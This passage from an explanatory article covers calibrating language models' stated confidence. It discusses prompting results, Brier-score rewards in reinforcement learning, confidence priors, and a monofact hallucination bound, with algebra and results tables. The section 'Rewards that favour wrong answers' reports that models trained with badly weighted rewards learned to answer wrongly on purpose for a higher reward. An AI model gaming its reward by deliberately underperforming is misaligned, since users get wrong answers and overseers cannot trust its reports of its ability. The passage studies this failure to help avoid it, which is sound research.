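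They recommend this as an easy remedy, since it needs no retraining. But the test makes almost any drop in confidence look like an improvement. The models had to rate all four options, three of which were wrong, so a model that rates everything at 100% has a calibration error of 0.75. If it rated everything at 50% instead, its error would fall to 0.25, even though it would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Several models were close to the extreme case, such as Gemma 3 4B, which had an error of 0.713 with percentages. In ordinary use a model rates only the answer it has chosen, which is correct much more often, so the benefit could be smaller.

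These studies don't cover the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026, and post-training methods differ between companies.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a guess costs nothing and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that it depends on both. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

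$$R = o - (q - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that the best expected score comes from stating one's true probability.

Their theorem states that the reward favours the answer most likely to be correct, together with an honest confidence in it. A little algebra shows why. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

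$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the average score is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that score is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average with a stated confidence of 60%, and 0.20 with a stated confidence of 100%.

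Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
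|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's error of 0.53 doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' findings, because Damani and colleagues measured the model's stated confidence, not the share of its samples that agree.

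With the correctness reward, the model's calibration error equalled its error rate on both sets of questions. The model evidently reported close to 100% confidence every time, and its calibration on HotpotQA improved only because it was right more often. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On maths problems, the same change reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

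Confidences can have a calibration error of 0.03 and still do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's average Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. Giving every answer a confidence of 62% would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.235, so the model's confidences contain only a little more information than its overall accuracy.

The training reward affects calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty does. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the calibration-trained model to skip that analysis, its error was 0.09. Training a separate model to predict whether each answer was correct gave an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, but this method requires running two models.

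### Rewards that favour wrong answers

If a reinforcement learning reward gives the Brier score too much weight, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose, because an absurd answer given with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this.

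Suppose that a correct answer with confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$, and that honesty about confidence is optimal. The best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is then $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, and its slope in $p$ is $f(p) - g(p)$. So a better chance of being right always pays as long as a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence. If the Brier score has weight $k$, this difference is

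$$f(p) - g(p) = 1 - k + 2kp,$$

which is never negative if $k$ is at most 1. Damani and colleagues' reward has $k = 1$, the largest safe value. With $k = 2$, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome also fails, even with a weight of 1. By the same kind of calculation, a deliberately wrong answer then earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Tan and colleagues report that models trained with unsafe rewards learned to deliberately give wrong answers to some questions in ordinary question sets.

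A safe reward may still give a model little incentive to improve on very hard questions. With $k = 1$, raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 10% increases the expected reward by only 0.01, compared with 0.10 under the plain correctness reward.

### Confidence levels the model never tries

The theorem about the reward describes the best possible behaviour, but training may not reach it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences a model states. They sampled responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any such training. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also had high confidences.

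Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence $c_i$, let $u_i$ be the expected reward for doing so, and let $J$ be the average reward over all the confidences it might state. Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, and the model outputs 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other. The training signal toward 40% is about 0.003. If the model output each value half the time, the signal would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong. Training therefore corrects overconfidence slowly when the model almost always outputs a high probability.

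When Qwen3-8B was trained on maths problems with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration error on maths tests fell from 0.344 to 0.145. On eight tests of other kinds, calibration error fell from 0.469 to 0.312 and accuracy fell from 45.4% to 44.0%. The model's confidence didn't reflect difficulty well. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on one set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

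To remedy this, they teach the model to use the whole range of confidences before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set a target confidence for each response. The target for a correct response is halfway between the question's success rate and 1, and the target for a wrong response is halfway between the success rate and 0. If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the targets are 0.8 for correct responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the average over all 50 still equals the success rate of 0.6. They train on equal numbers of responses for each target, and use the wrong responses only to teach confidence, so the model doesn't imitate the faulty reasoning. With this extra stage, calibration error after reinforcement learning was 0.086 on the maths tests and 0.182 on the others.

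The remaining error outside the training domain isn't surprising. A model trained with this reward learns how often it is right on the training questions, and it may be right much more or less often on other questions.

### Comparison with the monofact bound

None of these results contradicts the monofact bound. The model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness and calibration had an error rate of 38% on HotpotQA. The bound requires a positive δ only if the monofact rate exceeds the error rate, and nobody has measured the monofact rate for this model. Some of the prompts also contained the paragraphs needed to answer the question, and the bound doesn't cover facts a model can read in its prompt.

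A stated confidence is also a different quantity from the probability of giving an answer. A model might memorise 60% of birthdays and always give one fixed guess for each of the others. Its δ would be about 0.4. If it added "I am 100% sure" to the memorised dates and "I am 0.3% sure" to its guesses, the expected calibration error of its stated confidence would be close to 0. Training with a Brier score can teach a model to add such statements without changing how it chooses the dates.

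The measures moved in opposite directions on HotpotQA. Adding the Brier score to the reward cut expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 but raised the error rate slightly, from 0.370 to 0.379. If each question has a single correct answer, the average total variation distance also rose, so the model's calibration got slightly worse by Li and colleagues' definition.

The base models' results fit the bound well. They were calibrated on factual questions that they often got wrong, much like the memorise-and-guess learner. The post-trained models became more accurate as their calibration got worse, but the bound does little to explain this. On MMLU, the average calibration error rose by 0.158, far more than a one-for-one trade would require for a fall of only about 0.05 in the error rate. The bound is also very weak for a test with three wrong options per question. Even without an "I don't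 know" option, it subtracts the ratio of valid to invalid answers, which is 1/3, so miscalibration is unavoidable only if the monofact rate exceeds the error rate by more than 0.33.
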